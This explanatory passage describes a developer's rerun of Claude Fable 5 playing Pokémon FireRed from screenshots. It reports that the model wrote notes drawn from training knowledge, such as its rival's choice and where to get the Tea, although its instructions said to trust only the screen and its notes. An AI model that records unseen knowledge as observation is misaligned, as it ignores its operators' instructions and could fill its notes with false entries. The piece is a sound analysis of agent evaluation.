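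Knowledge from training still gets into notes. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed using only screenshots of the game. An independent developer repeated the start of that run with a program that gave the model one screenshot and its own notes each turn. Fable won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Some of its notes came from experience. After bumping into a ledge and finding the way around, it wrote down that ledges can be crossed only downwards, and that note remained through dozens of summaries.

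Other notes described things that Fable hadn't seen yet, although its instructions told it to trust only the screen and its notes. At turn 78, it wrote down which creature its rival was about to choose. It also noted which city to visit and whom to talk to there to get the Tea that a guard wanted, 141 turns before the game gave it the Tea. These notes were useful because Fable remembered FireRed correctly. In a changed version of the game, the same habit could fill its notes with false entries. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* therefore recommends testing agents on less well-known games.
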